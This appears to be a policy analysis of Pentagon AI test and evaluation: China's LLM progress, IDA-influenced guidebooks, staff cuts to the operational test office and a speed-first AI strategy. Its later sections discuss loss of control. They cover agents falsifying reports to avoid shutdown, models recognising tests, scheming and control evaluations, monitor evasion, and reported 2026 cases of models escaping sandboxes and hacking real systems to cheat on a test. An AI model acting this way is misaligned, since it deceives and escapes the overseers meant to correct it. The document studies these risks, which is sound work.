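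The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, released on December 23, 2025, found that Chinese companies and universities made progress on language models in 2024 that "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*. The Pentagon listed three military uses for such models: writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for commanders, and tailoring false or persuasive content to particular audiences. The third could solve a problem described in the previous year's report, which noted that Chinese military researchers had complained of too few staff who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing propaganda.

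The Pentagon wrote that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to put recent commercial advances into military systems, which doesn't mean the PLA has done so. The comparison covers 2024, so it was a year old when published and is nearly two years old now.

Adding a commercial model to a military system does not make it reliable, and the United States faces the same problem. In the month the report came out, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to millions of its staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. A Chinese headquarters that summarizes intelligence with DeepSeek and an American one that does so with Gemini both need to know how often the summaries will omit a warning.

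### Is careful testing a handicap?

Chinese experts seem to doubt that China could get better weapons by skipping testing, which is what would justify the commission's fear. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, reports their concerns that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians, attack friendly forces, or simply be less effective. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles and found that the PLA acknowledged the risks of malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. IDA and SEI describe much the same problems.

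An army has selfish reasons to care about some of them. A detector that mistakes its own side's tanks for the enemy's is a bad weapon under any government, so time spent finding that fault is not a handicap. The incentive is weaker for faults that mainly hurt foreign civilians, and the commission may be right about those. The Chinese articles show that officers worry about killing civilians, but not how many tests a Chinese weapon must pass or what happens when it fails one.

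Each country also uses the others to justify moving faster. Edmonds and colleagues attributed the Russian belief that full autonomy is inevitable partly to what Russians think the United States and China intend. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (CNA, June 2022) described a *PLA Daily* article that used a DARPA project to argue that future wars would involve self-organizing groups of people and machines. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reported that Chinese military commentary on American wartime use of AI increased again in early 2026. If American officials shorten tests because they expect China to do so, they will give Chinese officers a new argument for doing the same.

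Russia's practice of trying tools in combat is the best evidence that a less cautious rival can gain an advantage. Russia quickly gets realistic data from facing an enemy who is trying to defeat the system. But much of that advantage comes from being at war, and combat reveals some faults more readily than others. Suppose new software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 40 to 60 percent. About 100 flights with each version would probably be enough to detect the improvement. If the new software also raised the share of attacks on the wrong people from 1 to 2 percent, it would take thousands of flights to notice, and someone would have to find out who had been hit.

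## Has the Pentagon taken up the advice on testing?

The Pentagon has put most of IDA's main ideas about testing AI into its guidance but has made few of them mandatory. Since May 2025 it has cut back the office that oversees operational testing and ordered its staff to field AI faster.

### From study to guidebook

In 2023, testers had little official guidance on AI. The National Academies studied the Air Force's AI testing that year but set no general standard for how much testing was enough. GAO found that the Pentagon had issued no AI-specific guidance for acquiring major systems that include AI.

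The Pentagon's developmental test office has since published two guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September 2025.

IDA was well placed to influence them, because it helps the office write its guidance, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The AI guidebook cites at least four IDA documents, including Tate's 2021 paper on trustworthiness, written for a Pentagon research office responsible for autonomy. It also cites a 2018 paper by David Sparrow, Tate and three IDA colleagues to support its advice on recording how a system makes decisions. That is the clearest public link between an IDA study and Pentagon guidance. The AI guidebook does not cite the 2020 roadmap by Porter and colleagues,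 although much of the guidebook's advice is similar.

IDA's staff may have written some of the matching passages, so the similarity does not prove that IDA persuaded anyone. Still, the office published both guidebooks under its own name.

### What the guidebooks recommend

The table compares four of IDA's recommendations with the guidebooks and with the binding policies they describe.

| IDA's advice | The guidebooks' advice | Binding policy |
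|---|---|---|
| Find out how the system decides | Check whether it makes decisions for the right reasons | Relevant staff must have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology |
| Obtain rights to the software and data | Negotiate access in the contract | Programs must validate the data they rely on, but have no general right to a contractor's data |
| Build in a way to record decisions | Put recording in the contract and consider keeping it after fielding | For weapons, programs must collect system data after the first operational tests, as the operational test office directs |
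| Let the system earn riskier tasks | Certify it for one task at a time | Some autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and before fielding |

The AI guidebook adopts IDA's central argument. It advises testers that they need to know whether a system made a decision for the right reasons, because a good outcome alone is not enough to predict what the system will do in other conditions. The self-driving car in IDA's example would have passed a test based only on outcomes until it reached the cliff road.

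**Data rights.** Porter and colleagues expected developers to resist sharing their software. The Department of Defense suggests bargaining with them by asking for bids with different levels of access and having testers estimate how much each level would save. For example, if a company charges $1 million more to open its software and training records, and that access cuts a $4 million test program in half, the open bid is $1 million cheaper overall. But it is hard for testers to estimate the saving before they have seen the software.

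The autonomy guidebook uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for recording how a system reaches its decisions. A drone, for example, would log its sensor readings, its internal picture of the scene and the steps that led to each decision. Testers could then tell whether a failure came from a coding error, a faulty camera or a lack of training data. But the Department of Defense acknowledges that resources for this are "lacking." It also acknowledges that the logs may not be enough to explain AI components, a weakness that IDA's proposal shares.

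The autonomy guidebook's version of graded fielding is "task-based certification," in which a system qualifies for limited operations first and for others as it improves. The guidebook compares this to the way human operators earn certificates during training, much as IDA compared weapons to medical residents. It leaves out one of IDA's most useful steps, recording the attacks a drone would have made. The only tool it recommends for this certification is a 2014 framework for writing requirements for information systems.

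The guidebooks sometimes disagree. The AI guidebook warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans," because people vary so much and it is unclear whether the machine should match the best person or the average one. The autonomy guidebook, published seven months later, recommends human performance as a baseline and says a future edition will include tools for measuring it. Its chapter on test resources is also still to come.

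### What programs have to do

A program manager can ignore all of this advice, since the autonomy guidebook states that it "is not a directive." For weapons, the binding rules come mainly from Directive 3000.09. Besides realistic testing, it requires programs to confirm that a weapon's autonomy software can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. When the software changes after the first operational tests, programs must check that critical safety features still work as well as before. They must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.

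These rules partly overlap with IDA's advice, but a program could meet them without modeling how the weapon makes decisions. Some of the rules also depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who decides what data programs collect after the first operational tests and how much retesting a change requires.

Another binding policy requires programs to verify and validate the data behind their decisions and products. The AI guidebook applies this to training data, but notes that the contract determines how much of a contractor's data the government can see. A program that did not negotiate access may therefore be unable to examine data it is required to check. Even where testers can see all the data, a representative sample may not be enough. If a system's most important job is to recognize something that appears once in 10,000 pictures, a model could miss it every time and still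 be 99.99 percent accurate. The guidebook therefore calls for evidence that the system works in the most important conditions as well as the usual ones.

The Pentagon has also been slow to update its policies to match advice on which the guidebooks and outside reviewers agree. Both guidebooks urge programs to involve testers early, while design changes are still cheap. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies and made 13 recommendations. GAO found that the policies for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect early involvement, according to a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The Pentagon had not addressed any of the recommendations by August 12, 2026, according to the same letter. GAO reviewed weapons testing in general, so this is only indirect evidence about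 AI.

### The cut to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to eliminate any "non-statutory or redundant" functions and shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, the order also cut 100 to 200 contract staff and gave the office until June 3 to end all contractor support. After a 60-day "acclimation period," the director could ask the deputy secretary for more money.

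Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 80 percent of the office's budget, which CBS News puts at roughly $377 million. He argued that an internal review had found nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Members of Congress have asked for the analysis behind the savings estimate.

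Counts of the earlier civilian staff vary. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians, while Breaking Defense reports 126 authorized positions, 106 of them filled. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorized civilian positions fell to 30 in June 2025 but rose to 45 by January 2026. The space and strategic weapons team fell from 14 positions to three and then rose to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and then rose only to five.

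The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some were canceled or merged and others were judged to no longer need oversight. The load per person still grew. Using the figure of 126, the office had about two programs for each civilian position before the order, nearly six just after it, and about four by January 2026. These ratios leave out the contractors, who had done much of the analysis.

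#### What happened to IDA

IDA was one of the office's main contractors. IDA told its staff in a letter that it had faced months of uncertainty but had considered this outcome an "unlikely event." CBS News could not determine how many IDA employees the order affected or which projects stopped.

When the order stopped IDA's work, the officials responsible for individual weapons lost access for about two months to the office's central collection of raw test data, which IDA managed. The Pentagon may not have intended this. Some of those officials were taking over programs from colleagues who had just left, and would have needed the data most. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon should have its own repository.

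IDA has resumed at least some work for the office. In June 2026 GAO described it as providing analysis and managing test data, but did not say how much of the earlier support had returned. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, including money for contracts with FFRDCs.

The cut probably hurt IDA's work on operational testing more than its influence on guidance. The 2020 roadmap came from IDA's Operational Evaluation Division, which specializes in the kind of testing this office oversees. The order did not cover the developmental test office, which published its autonomy guidebook four months later.

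#### Did the cut make weapons less safe?

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging." The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the Pentagon will eventually waste far more on faulty weapons than it saves. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that staff had taken on more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. Staff told GAO that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults.

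Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault. But this is weak reassurance only a year after the order, since a smaller office is also less likely to find faults.

GAO did not look at AI programs separately either. The most relevant warning for AI concerns the "middle tier of acquisition," a fast route for prototypes and new equipment. In February 2026 the operational test office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on this route, and some of its staff feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid certain tests. AI projects under pressure to move quickly are obvious candidates for this route.

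### The order to move faster

In an AI strategy signed on January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He did not define "alignment," a term AI researchers use for how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend.

Hegseth reasons that commercial AI improves so quickly that a military using last year's models will fall behind. He therefore wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. The strategy lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers," along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law.

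That power matters because few of the testing rules are set by law. The board could presumably waive the test rules in Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy, but not the assessment framework that Congress ordered in section 1533. The under secretary for research and engineering, whose office published both guidebooks, is responsible for setting up the board.

The 30-day target leaves little time to gather evidence. Suppose experts can check 100 of a new model's intelligence summaries each working day, or 2,000 in 20 working days. If none of those omitted an important warning, the experts could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such omissions was below about one in 670. To show with the same confidence that it was below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 summaries with no omissions. Checking that many would take 300 working days, and the company would probably have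 released a better model by then.

Hegseth's argument has some force, because if a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, delaying it for a year of testing leads to avoidable mistakes. But the Pentagon can't know that the new model is better for its own work until someone compares the two. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but does not specifically require error rates.

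IDA's graded fielding would be a reasonable compromise. Staff could get a new model quickly for low-risk work, while testers recorded its mistakes before anyone used it to plan an attack. The strategy's call for continuous field experiments would fit this approach if the first users had limited permissions. But one of the strategy's main projects will develop AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution," the steps that end in an attack.

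The strategy does help testers in one way. It orders program managers to use modular designs and to get enough documentation for another company to replace a component without the main contractor's help. Hegseth wants this so that the Pentagon can swap in better parts, but it would also make each module easier to test separately, as IDA recommends. Testers still would not be able to see how a neural network inside a module makes its decisions.

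The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. If each of those users received one answer a day and one answer in 670 contained a serious error, the platform would produce more than 2,000 serious errors a day. Most would probably concern routine office work, but the platform is also used for military planning. A later Navy strategy repeats the trade-off between speed and alignment.

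### What outside critics want

CNAS, a Washington think tank, published *Safe and Effective* in March 2025, before the staff cuts and the new strategy. It calls for contracts that require companies to disclose how they designed a system and which parts use AI, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI." It also recommends identifying systems that need special tests by their characteristics instead of relying on companies or program offices to label them. IDA had made much the same recommendations five years earlier. Contracts probably did not routinely include such terms by 2025, since CNAS was still asking for them.

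CNAS also wants some testing to go faster. The Pentagon's safety rules are written for tests that may put a crew at risk, so CNAS suggests adapting them for machines with nobody on board. It also suggests giving testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so that each program does not have to build its own. Both changes could save time without reducing the evidence that tests produce.

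CSIS is more concerned with language models. It credits the Pentagon's AI office with detailed test guidelines but argues that they lack a working set of benchmarks based on military tasks. CSIS wants testers to treat a model like a junior staff officer and judge how well it interprets a commander's intent when the situation is unclear. It warns that without such tests, the Pentagon may build a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster."

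CSIS also recommends "uplift studies," in which people do the same task with and without AI. For example, 20 planning teams could work on the same problem, ten with a model and ten without, and judges could score the plans without knowing which teams had used the model. This would measure the effect on missions that Hegseth wants to know about and show when the model made plans worse. With ten teams in each group, though, the study would detect only a large difference.

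### Has the advice changed any real tests?

There appears to be no public record of a weapon program that has followed IDA's approach from start to finish. The guidebooks show what the developmental test office recommends, but not how many programs have followed the advice. A contract that gives testers access to decision logs would be better evidence, as would an approval that limits a drone to searching until its recorded choices justify letting it do more. Such programs may exist without a public record, because contracts and test plans are often confidential.

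Funding is also a poor guide to whether the Pentagon has taken the advice. The operational test office lost most of its budget, but IDA continued to support both test offices, and the Pentagon does not publish how much of that support concerns AI. In its *2025 Annual Report*, the operational test office (DOT&E) promises to overhaul test policy and manuals and to use data from a program's whole life, including contractors' tests and the use of early versions in the field. This could give testers more of the evidence that IDA wanted, but a smaller staff would have to analyze it.

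The operational test office's annual reports would be the natural place to look for changes in practice, because they describe test results for individual weapons. But by July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified reports from the office's website. In its letter, Senator Warren's office argues that the law requires a version without restrictions on its release, and asks when the reports will return.

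## Do defense research centers study loss of control and frontier AI risk?

IDA's advice on testing, which the Pentagon has partly adopted, is mostly about AI systems that make mistakes. Little of it covers capable systems that work around the people in charge of them. That gap matters more now than in 2020, when IDA published its roadmap, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents left their test environments and broke into real computer systems. People call such events a loss of control, but they use that phrase for three different problems.

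### Three meanings of loss of control

Suppose a headquarters uses an AI agent to order ammunition for its units. The officer in charge could lose control of it in three ways:

- In a malfunction, a software fault makes the agent order the wrong shells, and the officer's command to stop never reaches it.
- In an overload, the stop command works, but the agent places 5,000 orders a day and the officer approves them in batches without reading them.
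- In a case of resistance, the agent has learned that officers pause it when stocks run low, so it reports full stocks in order to keep working.

Engineers can fix a faulty stop command, and the headquarters can hire more reviewers or slow the agent down if reviewers are overloaded. Neither helps if the agent falsifies the reports the officer uses to decide whether to stop it.

The Pentagon's principle that AI should be "governable" mainly addresses malfunctions. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) describes a governable model as one that its developers or users can control and disengage if necessary, and whose unintended consequences they can limit. Directive 3000.09 applies a similar idea to weapons, which must stop an engagement or request operator input if they can't stay within their limits. A system that resisted correction would also violate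 the principle. But engineers usually test an off switch on a system that does not resist being shut down, so the test is weak evidence that the switch would work on a system that might.

Overload is already a practical concern. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee in May that the office had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He also reported that the GenAI.mil platform had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. If each agent took 20 actions a day, checking all 1.2 million would take 2,500 reviewers, each checking one action a minute for eight hours. Many of the agents probably do routine office work that needs no such review, but someone has to decide which agents need it.

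In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, told the Senate that in an extreme case, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have a reason to resist being turned off. An AGI would match or exceed people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It might pursue goals that its designers did not intend, and turning it off would stop it from reaching them.

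Published definitions often combine these problems. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses the term when a model departs from its authorized limits and its operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. Both definitions could cover an overloaded officer as well as a deceptive agent. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Pistillo, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and notes that a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require developers to assess and reduce the risk.

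### What some of the centers' studies cover

The table sorts a selection of the centers' public work by the kind of loss of control it addresses.

| Center | Documents | Malfunction | Overload | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | The 2020 roadmap by Porter and colleagues; the Institute for Defense Analyses brochure on its AI services | Covered in detail | Covers operators' workload and trust | No method aimed at it |
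| CNA | Lewis's 2018 report on AI and war; the 2021 study by Stumborg and colleagues | Covered in detail | Asks whether operators only press a button when prompted | Lewis thought it would require general AI, decades away if possible at all |
| Lincoln Laboratory | The Hanabi and logic experiments; an AI Accelerator project on language models | The project covers invented facts, leaks and systematic failures | The logic experiment found that people often approve unsafe rules | Not their subject |
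| SEI | Lessons from its AI incident team; the 2024 white paper with OpenAI | Covers software flaws and attacks | Not their main subject | The white paper covers how to test whether a model can hack, but not whether it would do so against orders |

These documents are only part of what the centers have published, and Lincoln Laboratory and SEI may well have relevant technical papers that aren't in the table. No IDA or CNA report devoted to loss of control or AGI is easy to find, and IDA's brochure doesn't mention either subject. IDA does offer red teaming and interpretability analysis, which could both help testers detect resistance. Someone who saw an agent evade a stop command could report it to CERT through FLARE-AI.

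### How far IDA's and CNA's methods carry over

Porter and colleagues expect that testing autonomous systems in pairs will miss some emergent behavior (surprises that arise when systems interact), because a problem in one pair can spread to other systems that depend on it.

This applies to office agents too. An agent that cuts spending might cancel an order that another agent placed, and the second agent might respond by ordering twice as much. The Pentagon's 60,000 agents could form about 1.8 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Testers could sensibly follow IDA's advice to concentrate on combinations that are likely, important to the mission and not checked by humans.

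IDA was thinking of accidents, but cooperation between agents to get around a restriction would also be emergent behavior. The agents might cooperate this way only when they did not expect anyone to be watching. IDA's proposed joint exercise could miss this behavior because the agents might recognize that they were in an exercise.

IDA's run-time monitors, which Porter and colleagues compare to an immune system, are a closer match. Engineers train one network to attack their own decision software, then train another to recognize such attacks. They can keep improving the detector without changing the decision software, so they don't have to retest that software. A separate monitor for the ammunition agent could likewise read each order and block suspicious ones, and engineers could update it without retraining the agent.

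However, the two monitors would have to look for different things. IDA's monitor looks for signs that an enemy is feeding the system deceptive data. An agent that reports false stock levels may have received accurate data, in which case there would be no attack to detect. A drone's vehicle detector can normally only label pictures, but an agent with broad permissions might also be able to alter its monitor, so the monitor would have to run somewhere the agent cannot reach.

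CNA's 13 dimensions of autonomous decision-making also apply to loss of control. Limits on where a weapon may go, records of what it did and a named, accountable officer would all be useful whatever caused the problem, especially if they did not depend on the AI's cooperation. For example, a patrol boat's gun lock should be a device that the boat's software cannot open.

#### When a system can recognize a test

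IDA's testers treat a system's behavior in tests as a sample of its behavior in the field. Graded fielding depends heavily on this assumption, because the system has to record what it would have done with functions that its commanders have not yet enabled. A vehicle detector should give the same answer whether or not the weapons are on, but a language model may behave differently if it can detect from its instructions or surroundings that it is in a test. Apollo Research calls such detection "evaluation awareness" and warns that it can undermine security assessments.

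A short calculation shows how much damage it can do. Suppose a model recognizes a test with probability r, and always behaves well when it does. When it fails to recognize the test, it misbehaves with probability q, just as it would in the field. The chance that it misbehaves in any one test is then (1 − r) × q. After 300 clean tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that this product is below about 0.01, so

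q < 0.01 / (1 − r).

If the model never recognizes a test, the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior in the field is 1 percent, as in the usual calculation. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, the limit rises to 10 percent. If it recognizes 99 in 100, the limit is 100 percent, so the tests rule out nothing. In that case, 30,000 clean tests would be needed to bring the limit down to 1 percent. If the model recognized every test, running more would not help.

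More realistic tests would reduce r. Testers could also examine the model's internal workings. IDA's roadmap remains sound on this point, since it urged the Pentagon to obtain rights to decision software and to record how systems reach their decisions. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access to models for much the same reason.

### A proposal to test the safeguards too

Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deceptive behavior in AI models, wants the Pentagon to add two kinds of test to its existing process. Scheming evaluations check whether a model pursues goals of its own while hiding its abilities or intentions. Testers would look for a model that disables its oversight, tries to copy itself elsewhere, deliberately performs badly, sabotages a task, secretly gains access to a forbidden tool or lies about what it has done. Apollo says models have already done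 several of these things in evaluations.

A model might pass all these tests and still be scheming, so control evaluations check whether the safeguards around a model would contain the harm if it schemed. For the ammunition agent, testers might instruct a model to slip harmful orders past the monitor, then count how many get through.

Suppose the monitor catches 95 percent of harmful orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. At 5,000 orders a day, it would raise about 50 false alarms, which an officer could reasonably check. If an agent placed 14 harmful orders, each with an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, there would be a 51 percent chance that at least one did. If the officer checked each alarm promptly and shut the agent down after the first confirmed harmful order, the chance would fall to 5 percent, because the agent's first attempt would have to succeed. The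 test should therefore measure the officer's response as well as the monitor's accuracy.

Apollo Research would begin these tests in controlled environments during development and repeat them in operational testing. The operational tests would start with unclassified, low-stakes work, and a model that behaved worryingly would go back to developmental testing. This closely resembles IDA's graded fielding, but testers would also plan for the possibility that the model is deceiving them. Agencies would decide beforehand what results they expected, and could write acceptable failure rates into contracts while waiting for new official guidance.

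Apollo Research might benefit if agencies ordered more of the tests it specializes in. The proposal is still sound, and an FFRDC would be a good choice to carry it out because it has no model to sell. Access to the models would probably be the main obstacle. Porter and colleagues reported that proprietary concerns had already kept testers from seeing how several systems made decisions, and AI companies may be just as protective of their most capable models.

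### RAND's work on artificial general intelligence

RAND, which runs three defense FFRDCs, has published openly on AGI. In his testimony, Mitre listed five problems that AGI could create for national security. AGI could give one country a decisive weapon, shift the balance of power more slowly, help nonexperts build dangerous weapons, act as an independent agent, or make countries less stable as they race to develop it. Only one of these problems involves loss of control, so even RAND's agenda is largely about what people and governments might do with AI. In an accompanying video, Mitre urged the government to plan for several contingencies, including loss of control.

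RAND also rehearses such crises in a series of exercises called the Day After AGI. Participants play the senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommend a response to a development in advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. These exercises are useful for planning because they examine how officials might respond, but they do not show how likely the crisis is or whether a particular model would cause it.

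It is unclear whether the Pentagon paid for any of this work under an FFRDC contract. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) places RAND's AGI initiative in RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The center is not one of RAND's three defense FFRDCs, which suggests but doesn't prove that the money came from elsewhere. Mitre's testimony does not identify a funder.

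Knowing who funded RAND's work would help explain the other centers' output. If a Pentagon office paid for it, at least one sponsor has been willing to commission public work on loss of control. If the money came from elsewhere, RAND's example would suggest that an organization that runs FFRDCs can do this research when it has other funding.

### The committee Congress ordered

Congress has told the Pentagon's leaders to study the subject themselves. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the defense secretary to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it together, and the other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the head of the Pentagon's AI office.

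The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, including those that approach or achieve AGI. It must forecast how the technology will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and consider how advanced AI would affect commanders. Its strategy must also cover people's ability to override AI. Under the law, safeguards must maintain appropriate human decision-making only "to the extent practical," which leaves the committee to decide how much control the Pentagon could give up.

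The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's legal mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public material by June 30 showing whether the committee existed or had met. Stanley is a member by law, but his written statement in May, six weeks after the deadline, did not mention the committee. There appears to be no later public sign of a meeting. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce a meeting, so the committee may be working privately.

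Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own. Its busy members may delegate the work to people with less authority, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the difficult questions. An FFRDC could do some of the analysis, which should be easy to order because the committee includes the under secretaries who are the primary sponsors of IDA's study center, Lincoln Laboratory and SEI. The defense secretary may also add representatives of "innovation centers" to the committee. There is no public evidence that any of the four centers is supporting the committee.

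Some lawmakers have asked for more. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defense secretary about the committee's importance to competition with China, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Basumallik and colleagues report that he also asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. In June, Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed an AGI Preparedness Initiative led by the Pentagon's AI office. The initiative would define levels of AGI, with attention to abilities such as "strategic deception," and run wargames about possible crises. At least half of its technical staff would need a graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and some staff would spend 90 days or more at AI laboratories.

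### What practitioners expected before the incidents

Many people who work in national security take loss of control seriously. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology. About 87 percent had worked for the US government or still did. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* that nearly half had served in the Defense Department.

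The survey's respondents estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent. One in four respondents put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10 percent or higher.

Respondents also doubted that operators could manage a failure. When asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior, 48 percent said it depended entirely on how people had implemented the system. Another 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible.

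These are opinions, and the sample is not representative of the Pentagon. More than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to choose that work. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for restrictions on superintelligent AI, supported the survey. Respondents may also have interpreted "outside human control" differently. Someone who pictured a drone that had lost its radio link might give a much higher number than someone who pictured a system that resisted shutdown.

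The survey closed on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's incidents, so the respondents were not reacting to them.

### What the 2026 incidents showed

CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment, gained access to the internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to do this. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. By August 6, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed incidents of their own, and WIRED had reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had also escaped its test environment.

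Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the incidents showed AI could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, deceive human operators and secretly collude on difficult tasks. They also ask what the models' instructions said, because a badly written test can make it hard to tell whether a model defied its operators or misunderstood them.

The OpenAI case has features of both malfunction and resistance. The models acted against their operators' intent and got past a barrier meant to contain them, which a faulty vehicle detector would not do. But people detected the attack and regained control. The case is strong evidence that models will break through limits to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that they would resist being shut down.

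The incidents also undermine the assumption behind IDA's roadmap that simulation is safe. Porter and colleagues wanted testers to do much of their early work in simulation because live weapons trials can be dangerous. But a simulation may also be dangerous if the agent being tested can use computers and find a way out. A center testing such agents would need to secure its test range first.

Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October bill that would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report their models' past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions. The companies would also have to disclose new worrying conduct within seven days of finding it material. If the bill passed and the Pentagon shared the reports with the centers, their researchers could study real failures rather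 than invented ones.

### Why is there so little public work?

The main reason is probably that the centers depend on their sponsors. Offices ordered to field AI quickly have little reason to request a study that might delay them. This would also explain why RAND's work on AGI comes from outside its defense FFRDCs, if the Pentagon did not pay for it.

Some of the work may be secret. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies. Vincent reports that the website of the Pentagon's AI office no longer gives basic details of its current priorities. But secrecy is not a complete explanation, because the centers have published general methods for testing weapons and securing AI while restricting particular results, and they could presumably do the same for loss of control.

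A shortage of skills is a less convincing explanation for the centers than for the Pentagon. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). But the centers already have much of what they would need. IDA offers red teaming and interpretability analysis, SEI has worked with OpenAI on evaluating language models, and Lincoln Laboratory has a supercomputer it could use to study models that anyone can download. Outside analysts have also shown that the subject is manageable, for example in CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on what AI alignment problems mean for national security.

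Some researchers may have doubted that the risk was real, as Lewis did in 2018. That view was common then, and it was a fair reason for CNA to concentrate on mistaken attacks. But general-purpose agents have since broken into real systems, so such doubts no longer justify ignoring loss of control. The centers can test whether an agent obeys a stop command when it has an incentive not to, even if people still reasonably doubt that an AI system will ever escape human control permanently.

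Timing may also partly explain the lack of public work. IDA's roadmap and CNA's main studies of autonomy date from 2018 to 2021, before language models could carry out long tasks by themselves. If a sponsor ordered a study after the July disclosures, the center has had less than five months to do it, and the sponsor would still have to clear the report for release.
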